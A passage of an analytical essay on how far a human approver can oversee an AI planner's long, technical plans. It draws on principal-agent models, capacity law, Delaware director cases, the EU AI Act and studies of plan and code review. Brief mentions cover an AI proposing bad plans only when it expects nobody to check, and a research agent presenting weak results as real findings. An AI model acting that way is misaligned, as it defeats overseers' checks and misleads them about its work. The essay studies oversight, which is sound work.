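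Laypeople are also poor at detecting false expertise. Hardwig thinks he could spot only the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, and would have to ask other experts about the rest. He offers laypeople no method for cases where the best experts disagree, so they must suspend belief or decide on some basis that isn't rational. For the manager, suspending belief would probably mean postponing what is planned for the weekend.

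### How much understanding is trust worth?

Hardwig asks whether relying on an expert is reasonable. A manager with limited time also needs to know how much understanding is worth acquiring when she only partly trusts the planner. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) helps with this question through an economic model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who signs whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes has only formal authority.

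In the model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several possible projects that look alike at first. The principal learns what each is worth to her with probability E, which rises with the effort she puts in. The agent learns what each is worth to him with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. On average, that project is worth αB to her, where α measures the congruence of their interests. In the simplest version, α is the probability that they have the same favourite, and his favourite is otherwise worth nothing to her. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

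E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

Suppose the manager understands one plan in ten (E = 0.1), the AI knows what it is proposing nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and a good plan is worth B = 1. If the AI's aims match hers closely, with α = 0.9, her expected payoff is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.829. If α = 0.3, her payoff falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.343.

She can make up for the missing trust by understanding more. With α = 0.3, she would have to understand about 77% of the plans, instead of 10%, to get back to 0.829. Each additional percentage point of E is worth 0.0073 to her when α is 0.3, nearly four times the 0.0019 it is worth when α is 0.9. Aghion and Tirole show that, in general, the principal supervises more when she has more at stake and when her interests are less congruent with the agent's.

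The model also explains how control can pass to the AI while the manager keeps approving its plans. A manager who oversees many subordinates has less attention for each, so she approves more of their proposals without understanding them. Urgent decisions have the same effect. If the AI sends her thirty plans a week, or one that she must decide on quickly, she loses much of her real authority even though she keeps her formal authority.

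She could try to increase α instead of understanding more. Aghion and Tirole suggest careful recruitment and training, rules that restrict what the subordinate may do, and pay that rises with the principal's profit. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Kolt warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents, which can act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret.

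### When a bad plan does harm

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an uninformed principal should always accept the agent's proposal, because at worst she gains nothing. A bad migration plan, however, can injure patients. Aghion and Tirole note that their result changes if one of the agent's possible projects would cost the principal money. She can then refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her verifiable information that rules this project out. The manager could likewise refuse to sign until she has seen the list of doses before and after the conversion, but she would have to know that doses were a danger.

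If she can't get such information, she has to weigh the possible harm against the benefit. Aghion and Tirole don't work out this case, but a small extension of their model covers it. Suppose that the AI's plan is worth B to her with probability α and otherwise does harm H. If she doesn't understand the plan at all, she should accept it only if

α·B > (1 − α)·H.

If a bad migration would do 50 times as much harm as a good one would do good (H = 50B), α must be greater than 50/51, or about 0.98. An AI with α = 0.9, which was good enough for her in the earlier example, is now far too risky to approve blindly.

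With partial understanding, the overseer can tolerate a larger share of bad plans among those proposed. Suppose she reviews each plan and never rejects a good one. Her approvals then do more good than harm on average if the share of bad plans she lets through is below αB/((1 − α)H). The table gives the corresponding share of bad plans that her review must stop.

| Trust in the planner (α) | Harm twice the benefit (H = 2B) | Harm 50 times the benefit (H = 50B) |
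|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | none | none |
| 0.9 | none | more than 82% |
| 0.5 | more than 50% | more than 98% |
| 0.3 | more than 79% | more than 99% |

The understanding she needs therefore depends on the stakes and on how much she can trust the planner's aims. Bad plans are harder to stop when they are longer or more technical, but she still needs to stop 82% of them unless such plans are also more likely to be bad. If she stopped bad plans only as often as Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands (13.6%), she would still need α to be about 0.977 when H = 50B, so her review would be hardly better than no review.

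The hospital partly controls the stakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends stricter safeguards for irreversible tasks than for reversible ones, and says that tasks whose results are hard to verify need either highly trusted delegates or expensive oversight. If the hospital kept the old system running for a week and had a pharmacist compare every dose before a nurse gave it, a bad plan might cause a miserable weekend but no injuries. With H = 2B, the manager could approve blindly once α exceeded two thirds. These precautions might protect patients better than thirteen hours of reading would.

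The trust is harder to establish, because the principal's knowledge of α is an assumption of the model. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the AI's plans are bad, experts would have to check about 150 of them and find no bad ones. Those plans would also have to resemble the one she is reviewing. Even then, an AI that proposed bad plans only when it expected nobody to check them could pass all 150 checks.

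## Do harder decisions demand more competent approvers?

How many bad plans the manager's review must stop depends on the stakes and on how far she can trust the planner. A separate question is what sort of person could stop them. Medicine, company law and, more recently, AI law all have rules about who is fit to approve what someone else has worked out.

### Fit to make this decision

In many Western countries, the law presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions. If a patient can't, she lacks decision-making capacity, and someone else, usually a relative, decides for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that clinicians judge capacity for one decision at a time. Someone with moderate dementia may be able to choose between two painkillers but not to weigh up heart surgery, and she may manage better at home than on an unfamiliar ward.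 It is therefore no longer enough to give her a general test of orientation, such as asking her where she is or having her count down from 100 in sevens.

Under the most influential account of capacity, from the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, a patient must be able to express a choice, understand the relevant facts, appreciate that they apply to her, and reason from them to a decision. A patient can understand the facts without appreciating that they apply to her. One elderly woman could repeat her surgeons' warning that she might die unless they amputated her gangrenous feet, but she kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed. Similarly, the manager might be able to recite that step 212 converts the dose units without taking in that on Monday a nurse will give a baby whatever dose the screen shows.

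In medicine, the required level of these abilities is deliberately low. Any acceptable account of capacity has to count most ordinary adults as able to decide most of the time, because people are free to run their own lives, even badly. Requiring patients to imagine what each possible outcome would feel like, as some theorists would like, would disqualify too many people, because psychologists have found that most people are very poor at this.

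This reason for a low bar doesn't apply to the manager. She is deciding about other people's children, and being an adult doesn't give anyone the right to approve a hospital's migration plan, so the hospital can set the bar as high as safety requires.

### Raising the bar with the risk

In 1984, the ethicist James Drane proposed three standards of competence for decisions of increasing danger. For a safe treatment that clearly helps, the patient need only be aware of what is happening and go along with it. If the treatment is riskier or its benefit less certain, she must understand the risks and the alternatives. To refuse an effective treatment for a life-threatening illness, she must also appreciate what refusing will mean for her. *Deciding for Others* (1989), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, defends a similar sliding scale. An English judge took a similar view in a 1992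 case about a patient who had refused a blood transfusion: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

Supporters of the scale argue that anyone who judges capacity can err by letting an incompetent patient harm herself or by overruling a competent one. The first error gets worse as the possible harm grows, so the tolerable error rate depends on the stakes, as it does for the manager. If the harm becomes ten times as great and deciding for herself is worth no more to the patient than before, the highest tolerable error rate falls to a tenth of what it was.

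The patient's abilities stay the same throughout. The encyclopedia compares her to a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. The student is equally likely to fail whether a bad omelette would spoil her breakfast or lose her a place at chef school, but that risk may be acceptable only in the first case.

Clinicians do use the scale. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. An assessor first found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a therapist established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Different people made the two judgements, so the lower risk may not fully explain the change.

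Ethicists are more divided. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications that took a position. Of these, 22 supported raising the threshold for competence with risk, 12 supported a fixed threshold but stronger evidence that the patient had reached it when the risk was high, and seven accepted neither idea. Part of the disagreement is about what "competence" means. None of the nine publications that treated it as purely a matter of a person's abilities supported a moving threshold, compared with 16 of the 17 that allowed it to depend on outside circumstances.

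### Competent to accept but not to refuse?

The bioethicist Mark Wicclair criticised the scale in *Patient decision-making capacity and risk* (1991) and later work. He warned that assessors who think a choice too dangerous can set the standard so high that no patient could meet it. Doctors may not override a competent patient for her own good, but that rule doesn't protect her if they can call her incompetent whenever they dislike her choice.

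The scale also has the odd consequence that a patient might be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. If she will die without a simple and safe treatment, accepting it carries little risk and refusing it carries a great deal, so refusing requires more competence. This seems incoherent to critics, because she would be answering a single question. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, sort decisions into kinds by the information that bears on them, and the same information bears on accepting a treatment as on refusing it.

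Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry. Brock added that accepting and refusing are different decisions because each requires different reasoning. The ethicist Govert den Hartogh thinks the asymmetry only concerns when doctors should investigate a patient's capacity. A refusal may give them a reason to test it, but if the patient fails the test, her consent wouldn't have been valid either. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) also treats the asymmetry as a matter of evidence. Doctors start by assuming that a patient has capacity, and a choice that would strike a reasonable person as very risky is a reason to doubt it.

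The manager, by contrast, needs more ability to approve an AI's plan than to reject it, unless the old system is about to fail. Buchanan and Brock presume that doctors' recommendations usually serve their patients, so refusal is the choice that needs scrutiny. The manager still has to find out whether the AI's recommendation is good, and rejecting it normally leaves the old system running for another week. This asymmetry is coherent. Many factories similarly let any worker press the emergency stop but allow only a few to restart the line.

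The hospital could also use the version of the scale that concerns evidence, requiring the same understanding for every change but better proof of it when more is at stake. For a new colour scheme, the manager's word that she understands the change might be enough. Before the migration, a colleague could pick a child on the ward and ask the manager to explain what will happen to that child's prescriptions over the weekend.

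### Stakes and complexity

A decision can be harder because more is at stake or because there is more to understand, and people often confuse the two. According to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, legal systems broadly agree that the preconditions for an intervention get stricter as it becomes more complex or severe. Wicclair suspected that complexity explains much of the scale's appeal, because risky decisions tend to be complicated. Others, including the ethicist Malcolm Parker, himself a critic of the scale, replied that a very dangerous procedure can be easy to understand and a fairly safe one can be very complicated.

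Anyone can understand one step in the hospital's plan, "switch off the old system at midnight and delete its backups", but it could be a disaster. Another step, reordering 3,000 entries in an archive of old labels, might be nearly impossible to follow but hardly matter.

The stakes determine how reliable the manager has to be, and the amount of relevant information determines how hard that is. Suppose a decision depends on several facts, her mistakes about them are independent, and any one mistake makes her judgement wrong. The table gives the highest error rate she could have on each fact and still be reliable enough.

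| Required chance of getting every fact right | 1 fact | 20 facts | 400 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,990 | 1 in 39,800 |

Going from one fact to twenty adds more difficulty than raising the required reliability from 95% to 99%. Real plans are easier than this, because many of the 400 steps don't matter much and a good summary can combine several facts into one. But the table shows why the two problems need different remedies. Keeping the old system running for a week reduces the harm a mistake would do, while a clearer explanation makes the plan easier to follow, and neither helps with the other problem.

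Doctors don't always require patients to know more when a decision is more complex. Nobody knows what an experimental drug will do, so a patient who had to understand its effects could never agree to try it. Her doctors can instead require her to understand that the effects are unknown. A manager could likewise approve a plan as an experiment if she knew how little anyone could predict about it, although she should then want to try it on one ward first.

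### How much do patients understand?

People can be capable of understanding something and still not understand it. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 103 studies of people who had been offered a place in a trial. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 53% understood placebos and 52% understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. About 55% could name at least one risk. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that most people understood that taking part was voluntary, but only a small minority understood randomisation, placebos or the risks.

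The studies used different questionnaires, and some participants may have understood an explanation and later forgotten it. People consenting to ordinary treatment might also do better, since they have no experimental design to understand. Even so, roughly half of these participants hadn't understood placebos, which take about a minute to explain. The manager has to understand 400 steps, many of which are harder to understand than a placebo.

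Trials can tolerate this partly because other safeguards come before consent. An ethics committee has normally examined the trial before anyone is invited to join, and licensed doctors run it. Someone who misunderstands what she signs is therefore unlikely to join a trial that would appal her if she understood it. In the terms of the previous section, she can substitute trust for understanding. But an AI's plan may reach the manager before anyone has screened it.

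### Directors and their experts

Company directors are closer to the manager's position, because they approve large, technical plans that affect other people. *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985, is the best-known case about directors who did so without understanding enough. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker at $55 a share, when the shares traded at about $37. He called a board meeting at a day's notice for a Saturday in September 1980 and presented the deal in a 20-minute talk. The directors approved it after about two hours, with no valuation of the company and no chance to study the merger agreement. Van Gorkom signed the agreement at a party that evening, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

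Most of the outside directors had run large companies themselves, so they plainly had the ability to understand a merger. The court held them grossly negligent because they hadn't informed themselves about this one. It didn't need to find that the price was too low, and it sent the case back for a lower court to work out what the shares had been worth. The directors settled for $23.5 million. (Delaware changed its law the following year, so that companies could excuse directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness.)

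The judges wanted credible evidence from the time of the decision that the board knew what it was doing. They did not expect directors to read every contract word for word, but neither a signature nor the high price was enough. The manager could provide such evidence with notes of what she checked on Friday, whom she consulted and which answers changed her mind.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on a report from an officer, an employee or an outside expert. The director must reasonably believe that the subject is within the outside expert's competence, and the company must have chosen that expert with reasonable care. The Trans Union directors invoked an earlier version of this rule and failed. Van Gorkom couldn't give them an informed report on an agreement he hadn't studied. The finance chief had told them that $55 was at the low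 end of the fair range, but his figures came from a study of whether a buyout could be financed, not from a valuation.

The hospital's chief pharmacist would be a suitable expert on doses in this sense, so the manager could reasonably rely on her written opinion of step 212, but not on her opinion about the timing of the data transfers. The manager also could not rely on an opinion about doses if the pharmacist had only glanced at the AI's summary, because that would repeat Van Gorkom's mistake.

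### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and so reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
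- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work. The Act also requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

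None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, which fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. An AI that plans a hospital's software migration might not be in either group, so the manager may never have these duties.

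Even where the duties apply, authorities will find it hard to tell whether an overseer is fit for the job. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. But a regulator can mostly observe only procedure, such as who was appointed and what training they had. Although Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, the studies of trial participants support the point. All the participants had been through a consent procedure, but many had not understood the information they were given.

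The Act also focuses on the overseer's understanding of the system, which is different from understanding one of its plans. The manager could know from her training that the AI sometimes mishandles dose units and still miss that mistake in step 212.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a more general standard in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that oversight is meant to reduce risk, and work out what a person would need in order to do that. Their first condition is causal power, meaning that the overseer's actions can make a relevant difference. The manager lacks it if the licence for the old system runs out on Sunday and the migration will go ahead whatever she decides. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option.

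She also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. Her knowledge can have gaps as long as she can still do both. The third condition is self-control, which an overseer lacks if she is exhausted or her job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The manager might lack it after reading for thirteen hours. Finally, she must have fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A bonus for finishing the migration on time could interfere with that, and so could a rule that she must write a report only when she overrules the AI.

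Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list because it matters only by helping an overseer meet the four conditions. A competent pharmacist is more likely to notice a wrong dose, but she cannot prevent the harm if nobody will act on her objection. They argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this account, it would be wrong to hold the manager responsible for the injuries if she has no real power to stop the migration or no way of knowing that it is dangerous. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that organisations can still make an overseer responsible for preventing harm without providing the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control.

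The AI Act covers most of the same conditions but includes little about intentions. Sterz and colleagues also criticise it for combining requirements as specific as a stop button with ones as vague as properly understanding a system's limits. They acknowledge that their own conditions are vague too. How much knowledge is sufficient depends on the context, and they don't try to specify the amount for any particular case.

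### When the adviser is an AI

Doctors, judges and lawmakers all want the approver to understand what bears on her decision and to be free to refuse, but they have avoided requiring her to know everything the expert knows. They become stricter as the possible harm grows. On this view, the manager can approve the migration without being a programmer, but she needs to know what it will do to the doses, or to rely on somebody who has checked.

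The rules for patients and directors can be this lenient because the expert is normally a person with a licence, a record and something to lose. A patient who understands little of her operation benefits because other surgeons examined her surgeon over many years, and because her surgeon fears being sued or losing the right to practise. A director can ask where a valuer trained and whether earlier valuations proved accurate. An AI has no licence to lose and pays no damages. Its record, if it has one, may come from a different version working on different plans. Section 141(e) is worded to cover reports from persons, so a director who relied directly on an AI's report would probably need another defence.

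The company that built the AI does have something to lose. According to Bauer, new European rules on defective products, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, impose duties to disclose evidence and let courts presume a defect or its cause where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. These rules give developers a reason to build safer planners. They do less to make an AI point out the weak step in a particular plan, as a surgeon might because she would have to answer for the result. The European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in 2025 and has not replaced it.

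The hospital could restore accountability by having the chief pharmacist sign for the doses and put her own licence at risk. The manager could then rely on her much as a director relies on a valuer. But the pharmacist would need to understand the plan well enough to deserve that reliance, and she would have to read the same 400 steps.

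## What happens to unaided human review as plans grow?

The time the chief pharmacist needs to read a plan grows in proportion to its length, but the number of ways its steps can affect each other grows much faster.

### Counting steps and combinations

A plan with n steps contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps. The table shows how long a reviewer would take to read every step, at two minutes each, and then consider every pair, at ten seconds each.

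| Steps | Time to read the steps | Pairs | Time to consider the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 minutes | 780 | about 2 hours |
| 400 | 13 hours | 79,800 | 222 hours |
| 4,000 | 133 hours | 7,998,000 | 22,000 hours |

The last figure is about eleven years of full-time work. Some faults occur only when three steps go wrong together, and a 400-step plan has more than ten million groups of three.

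Most pairs of steps don't need checking, because most steps don't affect each other. If each step could affect at most five others, the 400-step plan would have no more than 2,000 pairs worth checking, and the 4,000-step plan no more than 20,000. Engineers divide large systems into separate parts partly for this reason. But the manager would have to know which steps can affect which. For example, step 90 might archive the patients' weights, which would be harmless if step 212 didn't need them to calculate a child's dose. The descriptions of the two steps might not mention each other.

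A reviewer who can't read all of a 400-step plan could read a random sample. If one step is fatal, reading 40 steps finds it 10% of the time. If the fault is visible only to someone who reads both step 90 and step 212, the same sample finds it about 1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a single fatal step, she would have to read 380 steps. But if 40 of the 400 steps were fatal, reading 40 would turn up at least one about 99% of the time. Sampling can therefore show whether the AI generally does poor work, but it is a bad way to find a single mistake in an otherwise good plan.

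### Ashby's law

A result from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, may seem to settle the matter against her. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances and tries to keep the outcome acceptable. Assume that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

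number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

A technician who faces twelve kinds of fault and has three kinds of repair will get at least four different outcomes, however she matches repairs to faults. To get the same outcome every time, she needs twelve kinds of repair.

The manager can only approve or reject a plan, and there are a huge number of possible bad plans. Rejecting any of them leaves the old system running, so one response deals with them all, and Ashby's assumption doesn't hold for rejection. His law would limit her if she had to repair each plan instead of just stopping it.

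Ashby also showed that a regulator can do no better than the information reaching it allows. If a good plan and a bad one look the same to the manager, she will treat them the same way. She needs a single bit of information, a yes or no, but we can't tell from the law how much work it takes to get that bit. One phone call to the children's ward might supply it, or it might take all thirteen hours and a degree in pharmacy. So we can't conclude from the law that an overseer has to match the complexity of the plan, or that a short check will be enough.

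### Too much to read, or too hard to grasp?

The manager may run out of time, or a step may depend on something she couldn't understand however long she had, such as a pattern that the AI learned from thousands of migrations and that nobody can put into words.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats the shortage of time as the more central problem. Overseers have many actions to judge, so they can spend only a tiny fraction of the labour available to the whole AI project on each one. The post also predicts that much of the danger will come from early systems that aren't far ahead of people. If the project spent its entire budget examining one harmful action by such a system, it would probably detect the harm, but it could easily miss it in the few minutes an action normally gets. A manager who reviews thirty 400-step plans in a 40-hour week has 12 seconds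 for each step.

If this is right, researchers can ease the problem without making people cleverer. In training, they could collect fewer judgements and put more effort into each, which would help if large models turn out to learn more from each one. They could also try to reduce delay, which the post separates from volume. An agent is idle while it waits for an answer, and an accurate verdict is of no use to a hospital if it arrives three days after the hospital changed systems.

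The post concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions. If judging an action would take more than the whole budget, it makes no practical difference whether an infinite budget would be enough. The disagreement is therefore about how subtle the actions of the systems that matter will be, and the post gives a judgement about that but no measurements.

A commenter raised a different difficulty, asking what it could mean to understand one left turn in a maze without understanding the whole route. A reply in the discussion gave the example of an AI that submits a code change. The reviewer needs to know what the change was for, what the surrounding code does and what the AI tested. She needs to know how good this change is, but not what the best possible change would be.

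That answer works for a change with a clear purpose of its own. It works less well for step 90, which fully achieves its purpose of saving storage space but causes a problem at step 212. An overseer who divides her time evenly over 400 steps and judges each by its own purpose will never look for that problem. Lack of time can also turn into something like lack of ability, because someone who understood step 90 in the morning may have forgotten it by the time she reaches step 212, and another free day won't help unless she has good notes.

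An experiment could distinguish the two problems by having reviewers look for the same flaw in plans of 40, 400 and 4,000 steps, with different amounts of time. If their success rate kept rising with more time, they had lacked only time, but if it levelled off at a low rate, they had lacked something else. The post calls for research of this kind, for instance on finding deliberately hidden flaws in code. None of the studies below varied the length of a plan while keeping its flaw the same, so they give only indirect evidence about how review changes as plans grow.

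### Reviewing an agent's plan

Most of these studies concern code, research papers, single commands or written answers. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) came closer to the manager's situation by having people judge whole plans. They recruited 248 people online and gave them six everyday tasks. For each task, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo had written a plan of more than ten steps, counting sub-steps, and an agent then carried out the plan in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plans first. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome.

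Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. The table covers the 127 participants who couldn't edit. Its last column gives the results for those who also left the execution to the agent.

| Task | Rating of the plan (out of 5) | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 84% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 94% | 44% |
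| Set an alarm | 5 | 96% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted both the flawed plans and the sound plans 87% of the time. If they had approved exactly the plans they trusted, P(approve if bad) / P(approve if good) would have been about 1, and their approval would have given no information about whether a plan was sound. Across all 248 participants, the correlation between a plan's rating and people's trust in it was 0.056, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The flawed plans were also for the riskier tasks, which should have made people warier.

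The ratings are a harsh standard for the credit-card plan, which usually worked despite its flaw. The currency plan is the clearest failure. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so the agent always left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule. Participants could reasonably say that they had missed a software quirk, not a mistake about money, but much of what can go wrong in a hospital migration is also a software quirk.

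Letting people edit the plans helped little. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They raised the average rating of the currency plan from 2 to about 2.3, and at most 13% of them got both transactions done. They also made good plans worse. In one group, the alarm plan's rating fell from 5 to 4.3, and its success rate was 75%, compared with 95% for people who couldn't edit it. People with more experience of language models were no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. This is awkward for rules like those in the European AI Act, which focus on the overseer's understanding of the system.

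Even a reviewer who judged every plan correctly would have approved many that led to failures. Among 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 ended with a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or couldn't produce a valid action. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Supervising the execution raised the success rate on that task from 6% to 23%. So someone still has to watch what the AI does after a manager approves its plan.

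GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when the study appeared, and current models would make few of these mistakes, but people would not necessarily find the remaining ones more easily. The participants also had little at stake, since each good plan or correct result earned them a bonus of five pence. On the other hand, these plans were about alarms and flights, and a plan for a hospital migration would be longer and much less familiar.

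### When the work outgrows its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026, a period when the volume of code to review rose. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they got into the product each month. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of new pull requests to AI.

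The company met its target after ten months. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed therefore rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32% / 11%).

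The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number she approved without a comment. Her capacity for detailed review seems to have been nearly fixed. She may have read some of the silently approved pull requests carefully and found nothing wrong. But the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewing each one as carefully as before would have taken more time.

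None of this visibly harmed the product. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. When people did review AI-written code, they took about 20% longer and wrote about 9% more comments than on other changes of similar size.

The figures may have stayed flat because human review never caught many serious faults, because the AI reviewers caught them instead, or because the faults are still there. Hao He and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss unfixed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and a company where fewer people read the code may notice fewer faults.

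The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other companies may change more slowly. It could also tolerate finding some mistakes late, because an engineer can usually undo a bad change to a program. Late discovery could be more serious in a hospital. If one went from reviewing 89% of its dose changes to 68%, a nurse might be the first to notice a wrong dose.

### Reviewers who have already done the work

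Unaided experts can still review AI work well if they know enough beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI research papers that weren't yet public. The agent had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, and further credit for experiments. The people who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

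They confidently rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering but had abandoned its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, then presented weak negative results from small or artificial data sets as real findings. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

This kind of review takes a lot of work. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and grading the papers took days. Ordinary reviewers have hours, and NeurIPS, the conference the original papers were written for, doesn't ask them to verify every line. The conference's experiments with two committees suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A comparable reviewer at the hospital would be someone who had already planned a migration of the same system, and a hospital with such a person would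 have less need of the AI.

The study also doesn't show that such experts would catch a subtle flaw. Kirgis and colleagues describe both papers as plainly poor, and the AI reviewers that the agent consulted over dozens of rounds never accepted them. The sample was only two papers. The experts also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A fairer test of oversight would mix sound papers with others that each contain one concealed error.

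Ordinary review becomes even weaker as the number of submissions grows. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. If reviewers wrongly accept 5% of bad papers, someone who submits 50 bad ones has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. The manager faces the same problem if an AI can redraft a rejected plan overnight, even if she reviews each draft as well as the last.

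Reviewers may also lose the shortcut of judging work by how well it is written. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that clear, thorough prose used to indicate months of careful work, because writing well took a lot of effort. AI now supplies such prose on demand, so Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly disregard it. Kostakos offers no data, and the authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found the agent's writing dense and unclear. But the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* do seem to have judged plans by their appearance. One wrote that "the plans look nice", and Gaole He and colleagues suspect that the flawed plans were convincing because of their orderly structure. The hospital's AI gives a reason for each of its 400 steps in good English, and the reason for step 212 is as well written as the others.

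### Why reviewers stop looking

Reviewers can also stop using abilities they have. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than at the start. The automated classifier showed no such decline, according to a post on the website Hyrax. Each command took only seconds to read, so length can't explain the testers' decline.

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that ordinary users of the agent approved 93% of its requests. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of requests that users rejected fell by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have started making better requests. Users reject 39% of plans, and Hyrax infers from this that developers read plans carefully. The results of *Plan-Then-Execute* give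 reason to doubt that inference, because most people who edited plans in that study were also willing to intervene, and they still made sound plans worse.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) tries to explain such findings. It is a position paper based on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. It attributes approval fatigue to answering one request after another. Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion too readily, can affect even the first request. The paper adds anchoring, in which people who see the AI's answer before forming their own tend to end up near it. All three could affect the manager, since she reads the AI's plan before making one herself and has 400 steps to get through.

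Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually the person who wants the job done. The manager has to look for reasons to stop a migration that she needs to finish. They connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less the operator knows about the current situation when she has to step in. (She may also lose skill over the years, which is a slower process.)

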